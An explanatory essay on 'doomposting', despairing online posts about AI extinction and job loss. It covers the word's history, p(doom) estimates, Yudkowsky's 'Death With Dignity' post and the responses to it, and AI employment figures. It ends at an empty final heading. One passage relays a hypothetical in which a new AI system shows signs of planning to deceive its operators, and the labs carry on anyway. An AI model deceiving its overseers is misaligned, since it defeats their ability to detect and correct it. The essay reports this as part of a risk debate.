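# "Doomposting": despairing posts about AI extinction and job loss, and the quarrel over the word

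## What "doomposting" means and where the word came from

Doomposting is publishing despairing or apocalyptic posts online, and a doompost is one such post. The subject can be the climate, a war or the economy. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), the word covers posts that say AI will kill everyone or end paid work, and that offer little hope that anyone can prevent it. Variants include "doom-posting", "doomerposting" and "dooming".

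The AI version grew out of a serious argument. Some researchers expect companies to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. They argue that a system with other goals could push humanity aside or kill it. Much of this argument took shape on LessWrong, a web forum. The AI safety community, which consists of the researchers, organisations and forum users who work on preventing such a catastrophe, quarrels over doomposting both internally and with outsiders.

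One of those quarrels supplies a real example of the word. On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the most pessimistic organisation in AI safety, published a LessWrong post proposing that humanity, with no realistic chance of survival, should try to "die with dignity". A commenter under the post was "disappointed that Eliezer would resort to doomposting like this". The commenter was no opponent. The same comment urged people who still had energy to press on, and allowed that writing the post might have done Yudkowsky some good. (It is a handy specimen of the word, not a known first use.)

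The complaint was about something Yudkowsky did, not what sort of person he is. The two are easy to confuse because "doomer", the noun for a person thought to be fatalistic about the future, now often means anyone in the AI debate who thinks AI may cause extinction. But a person can hold that view for years without doomposting, and people who never think about extinction can still doompost about their jobs.

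### Doomers, from peak oil to 4chan

"Doomer" is older than the quarrel over AI. According to *Doomer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of memes, the word appeared as early as 2008 in peak-oil communities, forums whose members expected oil production to fail and society to collapse with it. Some of these doomers planned to survive the collapse and gave others practical advice. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, ran a website that encouraged readers to modify their homes and reconsider having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival tips for fellow doomers, told them to "adopt a positive attitude".

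Ten years later, the word became the name of a cartoon character. According to the same entry, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan introduced the Doomer on 16 September 2018 as a new version of Wojak, a simple cartoon man whom users redraw to stand for different types of people. The Doomer was 23, wore a black beanie, smoked, drank too much and had "no hope of career advancement". The date and place of his debut are uncertain. The entry says he first appeared on 4chan's business board, but other accounts say it was a board called /r9k/, and a summary timeline in the entry itself gives the date as June. The word's meaning had more clearly changed, because the 4chan Doomer had given up on making plans, as peak-oil doomers had done.

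*Doomer* describes the tone of the memes as usually self-deprecating, and reports that 4chan users took up the character to talk about their own depression. In this tradition the gloomy figure represents the person who posted it, which helps explain why someone might cheerfully admit to doomposting.

People also used the word in climate politics, where it became an accusation. Jonathan Franzen's 2019 *New Yorker* essay, which argued that people could no longer avert climate catastrophe, brought "doomer" to general readers. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, had published a paper saying that a near-term breakdown of civilisation was inevitable and that people should prepare for it. Readers had downloaded it more than half a million times by March 2020. The climate scientist Michael Mann called the paper "pseudo-scientific nonsense" and said that its "doomist framing" led to the same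 inaction as outright denial of climate change. These are separate charges, because a forecast's accuracy doesn't determine whether it demoralises readers or spurs them to act. Both carried over into the quarrel about AI, where people often make them together.

### "Doomscrolling" and the "-posting" ending

"Doomscrolling" is the habit of continuing to read bad news that makes the reader feel worse. The etymology site Wordorigins, in *doomscroll / doomscrolling* (2020), traces today's sense to a tweet of 8 October 2018 whose writer thanked someone "for breaking the spell of my doom-scrolling". Know Your Meme's *Doomscrolling* cites a tweet from a day earlier, by a user who was taking a break from the habit. Dictionary.com's entry *doomscrolling* says "first recorded in 2016" but gives no example. October 2018 is the safer date because there are tweets to support it.

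For a year and a half, hardly anyone noticed. Then on 14 March 2020, as the pandemic cancelled academic events, Ellen Muehlberger, a University of Michigan professor with some 3,850 followers, asked on Twitter whether people wanted to keep "nervously doomscrolling" or brush up on a language. According to *doomscroll / doomscrolling*, use of the word then exploded. The *Winnipeg Free Press* was explaining it to readers by 24 March and the *Times of India* by 28 March.

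Doomposting is the writer's counterpart to the reader's doomscrolling, and the parallel makes the word easy to understand at first sight. Both words suggest that the behaviour is compulsive. Hugo Lindgren of *New York* magazine expressed the same suspicion more rudely in February 2009, during the financial crisis, when he coined "pessimism porn" for the thrill that some people got from predicting economic collapse. He thought it gave them an illusion of control and a feeling of superiority to everyone who had not seen the disaster coming. Critics of AI doomposts sometimes make much the same complaint.

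People attach "-posting" to almost anything. Merriam-Webster has an entry for "vaguepost", meaning to post something cryptic and leave readers guessing, and finds all its forms in use since at least the mid-2010s. Someone who does this is a "vagueposter", and "doompost", "doomposted" and "doomposter" follow the same pattern. The ending also appears in "shitposting", which means publishing deliberately crude, silly or worthless posts, and related words carry some of its suggestion of low effort. Calling an essay doomposting therefore describes it as bleak and also hints that its writer dashed it off in a mood. That hint can be unfair, as with Yudkowsky's post, which ran to several thousand words and answered a long series of objections.

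In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling", a related term for issuing alarming statements about their own products. He imagines Ford publishing a glossy paper to warn that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and explaining that it can do nothing while less careful carmakers exist. Newport is criticising people who sell the product they warn about, rather than people in despair.

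### How "doom" became a technical term

Meanwhile, people in AI safety had begun to use the term p(doom) for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The "p" is mathematical notation for probability. The programmer Tim Tyler used the term in a LessWrong comment in 2009, presumably for the first time. It remained in-group shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and two of the most eminent AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI.

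Estimates of the risk vary widely. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put it below 0.01% in 2024, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts it above 99.9%. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the chance that AI would cause extinction, or some similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within a hundred years. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

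These estimates often measure different things. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave about a 50% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. Hinton's own impression is more than 50%, but he gives 10–20% once he takes other people's views into account. Critics of the term, including Isaac King on LessWrong, complain that people who use it rarely specify which outcomes count, over what period and on what assumptions.

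"Doom" stopped implying despair, at least among people who talked about p(doom) every day. An engineer who says "my p(doom) is ten percent" thinks there is a 90 percent chance that things will not end in catastrophe, but outsiders may hear only the alarming word. P(doom) also doesn't usually cover unemployment, so a person can write a despairing post about the end of paid work and have a p(doom) of zero.

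### Forecasts, warnings and despair

People apply "doomposting" to posts that are doing quite different jobs. The differences show up best side by side, so here are three short posts, all of them invented. The writer of this one argues for a forecast:

> *(Invented.)* I put the chance that AI kills most people by 2050 at 40%, mostly because I assume labs will hand their research over to systems nobody can check. If we get a reliable way to read a model's goals, I'd lower that to 10%.

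In the next, the writer gives a warning and wants something done about it:

> *(Invented.)* The committee votes on the testing bill on Thursday. Without it, nobody outside the companies gets to examine these models before release, and one of them could kill us all. Ring your representative before then.

And this is an expression of hopelessness:

> *(Invented example.)* Why am I even finishing this degree. There won't be a job at the end of it, and a couple of years later the machines finish the rest of us off. Nobody is going to stop it. Enjoy the summer, I guess.

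Only the student's post is a doompost in the narrow sense. The forecaster gives a frightening number, but also states the assumption behind it and the discovery that would lower it, so a reader can argue back. The campaigner is alarmed, but asks people to ring a representative, which makes sense only if the vote matters. The student's whole post depends on the claim that nobody will stop it, but the student doesn't support that claim or suggest anything readers could do.

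The probability a writer gives doesn't determine which kind of post it is, since someone who says 95% may go on to discuss what might help, and someone who says 5% may be unable to get out of bed. A careful argument that catastrophe is nearly certain and has no remedy is harder to classify. It is a forecast, but some readers will finish it feeling just as the student does. Whether it counts as doomposting depends on whether one judges the reasoning or the effect, and much of the quarrel over the word arises because people are judging different things.

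Some people worried about AI already sort posts along roughly these lines. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write, the discussion *A request to keep pessimistic AI posts actionable* accepts that there will be pessimistic posts but asks that they give readers something to do. One commenter there ranks despair, resignation and "black-pilled" pessimism (internet slang for a settled belief that nothing can improve) among the least useful emotions to stir up, because they go with waiting passively for disaster. The commenter thinks other emotions can move people to act together against a shared threat. This distinction separates the campaigner's post from the student's, though the psychological claim behind it needs its own evidence.

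### Who uses the word, and of whom

People use the word half-jokingly about themselves, to admit that they have been gloomy in public again. Allies in the AI safety community use it as criticism, as the LessWrong commenter did, when they share a writer's fears but think the post will weaken efforts to address them. Opponents use it as an insult. They include supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible.

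Sceptics who don't want to speed up AI also use words related to "doomposting". The journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, lists "AI doomerism" next to hype about artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work), under a subtitle about a billionaire campaign "to profit from your panic". Unlike allies who complain of doomposting because they find the fear reasonable but the post unhelpful, Tenbarge rejects the fear itself and asks who gains from it.

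### The mood of late 2026

Tenbarge was writing on 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon announced in a viral thread on X that he was resigning from Anthropic over fears about what the big AI companies were doing. He had reportedly worked there for about six weeks, or a few months at most. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, the technology writer Brian Merchant (2026) describes answering anxious questions that week from people who seldom talked about AI. Coxon had said that almost everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic saw a decent chance of their systems killing us all by the end of the decade, and that the companies were not "acting responsibly". In the narrow sense of the word, this is closer to a warning than to a doompost, because calling a company irresponsible implies that it could behave otherwise. But many of the people who shared the message, or lay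 awake over it, may have remembered only the part about everyone dying.

By November, AI was one of several things people dreaded. In *The internet's latest obsession*, the Axios reporter Josephine Walker (2026) described social media feeding a belief that the end was near and persuading people to stock up on food, water and generators. Viral posts repeated the advice, and when an interviewer asked President Trump about it, he said Americans had no need to stock up. The commentator Tucker Carlson, who had 17.9 million followers on X, alleged that Israel's prime minister was pressing Trump to attack Iran again, potentially with a nuclear weapon. Walker also listed worries about health costs, thin savings, house prices and AI, which might cut jobs, enable a cyberattack or help someone engineer a deadly disease.

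The people buying generators have more in common with the peak-oil doomers of 2008 than with the young man in the beanie. Michael Mills, a researcher at the University of Kent who has studied doomsday preppers for more than a decade, told Walker that their fears are "an overall reaction to uncertainty in most cases", rather than a response to one scenario, and that they flare up around elections. Mills studies people who prepare for disaster, not people who post about it, and Walker's report relies on viral examples rather than a count of posts. But if Mills's account also holds for doomposters, some of them are expressing a general dread that they happen to attach to AI, and a better argument about alignment would do little to cheer them up.

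## Why pessimists post despair, and why some joke about it

Yudkowsky's gloom was about AI in particular, and he gave reasons for publishing it. His post of 1 April 2022, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", started from the premise that nobody had solved alignment or was on course to solve it. He wrote that MIRI had tried and failed, but at least knew that it had failed.

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the work of Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks. In the story, the work goes well enough for someone at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, to spot signs that a new system may be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what they can do, and nobody knows. The signs are ambiguous and rival labs are close behind, so the managers carry on. Yudkowsky thought that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy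 the world about a year later.

Anyone who believes humanity's chance of survival rounds to 0% will struggle to stay motivated, because doubling that chance still leaves it at about 0%. Yudkowsky's answer was that people should stop aiming to survive and instead try to "die with dignity", by which he meant improving humanity's odds by whatever amount they could. He expected humanity to die anyway, but people can still succeed at improving the odds slightly.

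Yudkowsky spent much of the post on how not to behave, and warned against picking a long-shot scheme and acting as though it will work, on the reasoning that everyone will die if it doesn't. People who make one convenient assumption rarely stop there, because they are tempted to make another when they meet the next unpleasant fact. A plan that depends on three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, has one chance in a thousand. The scheme also takes people and money away from work that might succeed if the pessimistic view turned out to be wrong in some respect. Yudkowsky allowed that it might be, but thought that only people who had kept facing their real situation would be ready to take advantage of it.

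He also rejected lying to keep people's spirits up. If honest people exaggerate how much hope there is, nobody can learn from what they say, and nobody will believe them when a real opportunity arrives. This is the strongest part of his case, and it holds even if his forecast is wrong. When someone who thinks survival is nearly impossible tells the public the chance is 30%, the public can't weigh or correct that person's real opinion.

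Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint in his resignation thread of September 2026. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he heard the same people express fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Coxon's message had 158 million views within two days and Hubinger's had 37.2 million, according to Stewartson's *AI could kill all humans!* (2026), a hostile blog post that treats such talk as industry propaganda.

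Though he spoke plainly himself, Yudkowsky wrote that people should not run through the streets "wailing of doom", because others would come to associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions, and that would make it harder to use any unexpected hope. He thought anyone who needed a breakdown should have it in private or with a trusted friend. He also wrote that hopelessness did not excuse extreme or unethical acts, since he saw none that would save the world. By these standards, he would disapprove of many doomposts.

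### Measuring dignity in bits

Yudkowsky gave dignity a unit, half as a joke, but the mathematics is sound. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and dignity is the logarithm of those odds. Written with base 2, for a chance of survival *p*:

dignity = log₂( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

One more bit of dignity means the odds of survival have doubled. A 0.1% chance is odds of 1 to 999, and doubling them gives 2 to 999, or about 0.2%. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and doubling them gives 2 to 1, or about 67%.

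| Chance before | Odds before | Odds after one more bit | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 198 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Every row shows a gain of one bit, although the last column varies widely. A graph of the chance of survival against log odds is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky placed humanity far along the flat bottom end, where hard work hardly changes the probability but gains as many bits as it would anywhere else on the curve.

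Bits add up, so ten of them multiply the odds of survival by 1,024, enough to raise a 0.1% chance to just over 50%. Yudkowsky conceded that humanity might not die if enough people contributed, but he told readers not to get their hopes up. He expected a handful of projects to add a few bits while bad news made the situation look worse.

The post doesn't advise giving up, since a person who quits contributes no more bits. When an imagined questioner asked whether dignity meant accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle, Yudkowsky replied, "Don't be ridiculous." He did admit to trying a little less hard than he had when survival seemed closer to 50%. He had burned himself out to some degree then, because effort made more difference to the probability at those odds.

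That admission points to a weakness in the measure. It gives equal dignity to a bit earned when the chance of survival is 0.1% and a bit earned when it is 50%, although the second does far more to keep people alive. Percentage points are a better measure for anyone who mainly cares about lives. Even by that measure the case for working is good, since an extra 0.1 percentage points for eight billion people would save eight million lives in expectation.

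### The April Fool's framing

Near the end, the imagined questioner points out the date and asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, and calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if things got that desperate. When asked how to decide which version to believe, he tells the questioner to work out what is true.

He said openly that the purpose was to leave "an easy line of retreat" for readers who might panic or do something foolish. Many serious people would tell these readers that there were thirty years left to fix things, and he expected those who were persuaded to be happier and less disruptive if they kept believing it.

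The date presumably protected Yudkowsky too, since it let him announce a bleak new strategy in MIRI's name without quite committing MIRI to it. But it also left readers unsure how literally to take him, and one commenter hedged by referring to "his April first identity". The joke also fits poorly with his argument against comforting lies. He hardly deceived anyone, because he half withdrew it as soon as he had made it, but a frightened reader could stop reading at "of course" and be comforted.

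### From research to a campaign

MIRI kept working despite its pessimism. MIRI (2025) says it focused mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022, then turned to raising the alarm about the race to build superintelligence. On its website, MIRI now writes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress the following January. But MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, which had a target of $6 million, raised just over $1.8 million from supporters, plus matching funds.

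The campaign calls for an international halt to dangerous AI development. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI's governance team published an annotated draft treaty to coincide with the book. The team's next proposal came in November 2025 (MIRI, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances in AI but leave people free to use current, safe applications. In the spring of 2026, MIRI published an op-ed in *The Hill* asking the US government to lead a global halt on frontier development (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026).

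Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that getting people to listen wouldn't be enough, because if one company was careful, another would cause the disaster instead. A treaty binding every developer would remove that problem, if governments could be persuaded to sign and enforce it. MIRI's conduct is good evidence that its leaders didn't mean the post as a surrender, though it doesn't show how other readers took it.

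### Gallows humour

On 16 September 2026, the first anniversary of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares published a LessWrong post of the same name with a colleague, Sabien (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's username). They subtitled it "One Year Closer" and gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". The joke works because they do think they are a year closer to everyone dying. They then ask for "all hands on deck".

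Yudkowsky's 2022 post contains the same sort of humour. He told readers that anyone who earned humanity one dignity point would personally die with a hundred. Elsewhere on LessWrong, a commenter consoled someone who feared that worrying about AI was a group mental illness: "No matter your objective p(doom), your relative p(doom) is 100%." The commenter's point was that everyone dies of something, so it is better to enjoy the good days and take a break from the subject if it only brings misery.

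Jokes are also common on r/singularity, a Reddit forum about runaway technological progress with roughly four million members. The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, a directory page, counted 11 recent posts labelled "Meme" and nine labelled "Shitposting", against 31 labelled "AI". One meme from November 2026 extrapolated a piece of celebrity gossip "by the current exponential rate" until the number exceeded the human population, and ended "We are not ready for what's coming." The meme parodies doomposts, and members evidently knew the style well enough to laugh at it.

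Some of the jokes are about money. In The Lurk Report's *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem* (May 2026), the newsletter writer Chimph described a thread on the same forum joking that Anthropic would reach 100% of the world's economic output in 21 months. Chimph thought such jokes worked by exaggerating a fear people already had, in this case that a few companies would own whatever replaced human work. A commenter in another thread argued seriously that a universal basic income "would be insufficient if 20 people owned everything".

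None of the people who made these jokes described themselves as "doomposting". Joking lets people admit to a fear without having to defend a numerical estimate, but as with Yudkowsky's choice of date, readers can't easily tell how frightened the writer is.

### "Something Big Is Happening"

Fear of unemployment and fear of extinction can lead people to do opposite things. A Futurism headline beneath Wilkins's *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026) was about an AI safety researcher who had stopped saving for retirement because he was so sure everyone would die. Matt Shumer, who wrote the best-known recent post about AI and jobs, told his readers to build up their savings.

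Shumer is chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant. In February 2026 he published "Something Big Is Happening", an essay of about 5,000 words, on X. It had more than 20 million views within a day and 65 million after two, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a newsletter article from that week. The podcast page Big Questions' *Something Big Is Happening* put the figure above 80 million about a week after publication, and by September Stewartson had it well over 100 million. (A view on X doesn't mean that someone read 5,000 words.)

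Shumer (2026) compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic closed everything. In *Something big is happening in AI*, the version he shortened for *Fortune*, he said that he was no longer needed for the technical part of his job. He would describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find it finished. He wrote that lawyers, accountants, doctors and writers were about to have the same experience. The people building the systems expected this in one to five years, he said, and some of them expected it sooner. He repeated Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and added that many people in the industry thought it conservative. He argued that retraining would not help as it had in the past, because AI would be improving at the new job too.

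Whether Shumer's post is doomposting depends on whose prospects one considers. He offered little hope that anyone could stop the change, and said that even most people in AI had almost no influence over it. But he also wrote, "I'm not writing this to make you feel helpless," and gave pages of advice, such as spending an hour a day experimenting with AI and being careful about new debt. The main benefit of this advice was getting ahead of other people, but tens of millions of them were looking at the same post, a flaw he half acknowledged. Chilson and Frazier (2026) replied in *Fortune* with *Something big is happening in AI*, whose title echoes his. They agreed that AI could do complex tasks at record speed but called his tone and his other conclusions irresponsible.

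### What the job figures can test

US unemployment was 4.4% in the month Shumer's essay was published. By November 2026 it had fallen to 4.0%, according to official figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Any reader who came away from the essay expecting mass unemployment within the year was wrong.

The November fall in the unemployment rate is less encouraging than it looks, because it happened when people left the labour force, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Employers also shed 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add around 90,000. These figures don't identify AI as the cause, and one economist Rainey quoted read them as a sign that the economy was so close to full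 employment that it was running out of people to hire.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that Goldman Sachs economists had found 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone. The monthly numbers have not climbed steadily either. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, a record, but only 1,265 in October.

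The count could be too low or too high. It covers only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it misses vacancies that managers quietly decided not to fill. But a company may also blame AI when software hasn't taken over anyone's work. Andy Challenger has pointed out that firms are moving the money for those roles into AI whether or not AI is doing the jobs. Faisal (2026) adds in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that the bank has not shown how it arrived at the total. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, but those jobs are little use to a laid-off graphic designer and end when the buildings are finished.

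The damage so far seems to fall mostly on people trying to get hired, who aren't included in layoff counts. Faisal cites a Stanford study from August 2026, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. That is a serious effect on the group Amodei's forecast was about, but it is still far less than the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

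The timing of these predictions makes them harder to judge. Shumer predicted that AI would be *capable* of massive disruption by the end of 2026 and said that the effects would take some time to spread through the economy, so a low unemployment rate this year doesn't refute him. Goldman's economists also expect a delay. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), they noted that the year began with fears of mass layoffs but the layoff rate stayed historically low, and they expected AI to displace more workers after 2027. They think employers will make many of the cuts in the next recession, because routine jobs such as clerical work disappeared in steps during the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020.

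It is hard to prove a forecaster wrong if he can always tell people to wait for the next recession, but Amodei at least gave numbers and a deadline. In May 2025 he said that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He has since sounded less bleak, suggesting that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will all do the remaining 10%. If unemployment, now near 4%, hasn't reached 10% by May 2030, his original warning about unemployment will not have come true.

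## What people inside AI safety object to

The commenter who accused Yudkowsky of doomposting in April 2022 was agreeing with an earlier comment by AI_WAIFU, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, which became the top-voted comment under "Death With Dignity". It opened with an expletive and didn't dispute the odds, but argued that whatever they were, making a dignified death the goal was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU expected to fight much less hard for dignity than for a future worth having (AI_WAIFU's example was "a catgirl volcano lair"), and suspected that other people were the same.

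Yudkowsky's post defined dignity so that someone pursuing it should make the same choices as someone pursuing survival. AI_WAIFU complained that readers would ignore the definition and absorb the post's mood, which would push them towards "ineffective doomerism".

### Does despair weaken effort?

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, another LessWrong user, landfish (2022), accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but wanted to rename it. A web search for "dying with dignity" brought up pages about terminally ill patients ending their lives. The proposed name, "play to your outs", comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a losing player's "outs" are the draws that could still win the game. A good player plans around getting one even when it is unlikely. Landfish thought the new name would lead people to do the same work in a better frame of mind.

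Landfish also had a little evidence from a leading alignment researcher, who had told Landfish the day before that Yudkowsky's constant talk of every plan failing had hurt their motivation. Landfish was fairly sure the effect was real but unsure how big it was.

Several commenters pointed out that the new slogan has a problem too, because nobody can list the ways humanity might survive as a card player can count the outs in a deck. People who see only one way may gamble everything on it and wreck other chances they never noticed. One commenter added that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves alignment, so the harm from a few readers persuaded to do something reckless could outweigh the benefit of cheering up many others. Another defended dignity as a practical tool, because people may be able to see that one plan is more dignified than another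 even when neither seems to change the odds.

AI_WAIFU got direct replies too. One person said that no longer having to pretend a plan would work was like noticing your feet on the ground, and that they found the ground a more creative and joyful place to live. Someone answered that the part about joy didn't ring true. Someone else said it did, though it hadn't at other times in their life. Vaniver compared AI_WAIFU to someone who decides early in life to build a time machine and refuses to give up because so much is at stake. Vaniver thought such a person should notice the evidence and perhaps invent a flying car instead. Vaniver also shared Yudkowsky's objection to comforting lies, and added that telling people alignment is easy reassures the companies building AI.

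Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, liked both the post and the comment. He thought they were strategies for different people, with Yudkowsky's guarding against losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU's against losing motivation. He advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked. This advice is sensible for a reader but less useful to a writer, who has to choose one tone for thousands of people at once, and Bensinger said he wouldn't recommend the "Death with Dignity" framing to everyone.

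In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink*, the mathematician Haggstrom (2024) changed his mind about whether Yudkowsky should show more humility. He had first thought so, since it might demoralise alignment researchers to hear the founder of their field say it would probably fail. A graph by Chris Olah persuaded him otherwise. It placed the possible difficulty of alignment on a scale from trivial, through building a steam engine, the Apollo project and solving P versus NP (a notoriously hard question in computer science), to impossible. Nobody knows where alignment falls on the scale, and the right kind of work depends on the answer. If someone with decades of experience thinks it belongs near the hard end, other people need to hear that. By keeping quiet he would help to create a false consensus, and a company might then release a system that had only looked safe in the laboratory.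 Haggstrom found Yudkowsky overconfident, but thought he could only be expected to give his own judgement.

Haggstrom then distinguished pessimism about solving alignment from pessimism about people agreeing not to build a dangerous system. Pessimism about alignment changes the difficulty of the problem very little, and he expected researchers to keep working on it because it is so interesting. But an agreement to hold back depends on each participant trusting the others, so if everyone believes that nobody else will stop, nobody has much reason to. He gave the example of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who, in a 2024 report, was hopeful about alignment, dismissed the idea that China might hold back, and recommended that the United States race ahead.

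By this reasoning, the most harmful sentence in a doompost is usually "Nobody is going to stop it", rather than the claim that everybody will die. The same reasoning makes Yudkowsky's record look better than AI_WAIFU's comment suggests. Haggstrom notes that Yudkowsky became somewhat less pessimistic about coordination in early 2023, when the public began to take AI risk seriously.

### Harm to readers

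Some people complain simply that the posts are upsetting. On the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, the user tcelferact said they found titles like "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" extremely tough emotionally and used the forum less because of them. Tcelferact suspected that some writers were subconsciously making other people anxious to feel less anxious themselves. The request that posts give readers something to do was meant to remedy this.

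Tcelferact's example of a post that passes the test was also by Yudkowsky. His March 2023 letter to *Time* was "emotionally harrowing", but in it he asked readers to support particular political measures. His forecast was much the same as in the post that had failed the test a year earlier.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who wrote the comment there about despair and passivity, would rather people felt emotions such as anger, moral outrage, a sense of betrayal and "steely determination". He thought effective altruists tried too hard to stay neutral, and that if they forbade themselves outrage they would have little left but despair. Miller admitted that outrage makes people tribal, can motivate violence and gets in the way of objective analysis. These are serious drawbacks for a movement that depends on judging evidence well. tcelferact was sceptical of posts that contained only outrage.

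The main reply was that truth should come before mood. One commenter wanted writers to favour the forum's "epistemic climate" over its emotional one whenever the two conflicted. Tcelferact had already largely conceded this by saying that nobody should censor a realistic appraisal. Someone else suggested tags so that overwhelmed readers could hide pessimistic posts that gave them nothing to act on. Tcelferact worried about missing important information, and thought there was something wrong with letting people filter out only the bad news.

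None of this settles what to do with an honest argument that catastrophe is coming and has no remedy. Asking writers to suggest an action would keep such a post off the forum or tempt its writer to invent an action, while the exemption for realistic appraisals would let it through unchanged. The request can reasonably catch posts whose writers could have suggested something and didn't bother.

There is also a practical objection to despair. *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, a LessWrong post by someone who thinks AI is worth "freaking out about", points out that the public has heard about too many crises and has to choose among them. To be worth people's attention, a crisis must be plausible, have massive consequences and not be inevitable. Persuading the public that AI will certainly kill them therefore gives them a reason to think about something else.

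MIRI (2024) responded to complaints about its tone by saying that it had considered the alternatives and chosen a blunt message because it thought bluntness had the best chance of success. It accepted that some people might discount it or stop inviting it to things in the short term, but expected to keep a reputation for straight talking. It also said that it was new to this work and very likely making some mistakes. This is a fair defence of blunt warnings, but it does little to justify posts that say there is no point in trying.

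### Is the doom really about AI?

In late 2022 a LessWrong writer called Valentine published "Here's the exit", a post addressed to people who were making themselves ill with worry. Valentine thought many of them had something like an addiction, in which thinking hard about the end of the world covers up an old pain they can't bear to feel. Because the thinking never addresses the pain, the dread comes back and they need to think about doom again. Valentine had lived like this in 2015 and 2016, and said it ended in a brush with severe depression and suicide.

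Valentine insisted that AI risk might be real. But Valentine argued that someone whose heart is pounding over a danger they can't affect in the next few minutes is "hallucinating" as far as their body is concerned, and can't usefully help until they "land on Earth and get sober".

Some readers recognised themselves at once. One wrote that they had escaped a similar spiral in 2018 by sheer luck. Others said their experience was "not even a little" like that, and that they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that decisions driven by deep fear often turn out badly, but objected to the all-or-nothing framing. He thought people had done almost all the good work in history while still partway through sorting themselves out. The user gjm objected to the claim that everybody's terror comes from pain unrelated to AI, but would have welcomed a post saying that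 *some* people's does.

One commenter challenged the rule about minutes with a puzzle. You are locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit code, and trying all 100,000 combinations at one a second would take about 28 hours. No single minute matters, but you still shouldn't delay. Someone replied that a pounding heart would still make you worse at entering the codes. That is fair, but it is a much weaker claim than that frightened people are hallucinating.

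I think the worst flaw is in how the theory treats disagreement, a flaw that commenters also noticed.

Valentine wrote that the need to hear an answer to "the real AI problem" was itself "coming from the addiction to the game". If every objection counts as a symptom of that addiction, no objection can succeed. The post was supposed to relieve feelings of despair, but it left one reader, who already limited their exposure to the subject, feeling awful and helpless.

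### A date to reconsider

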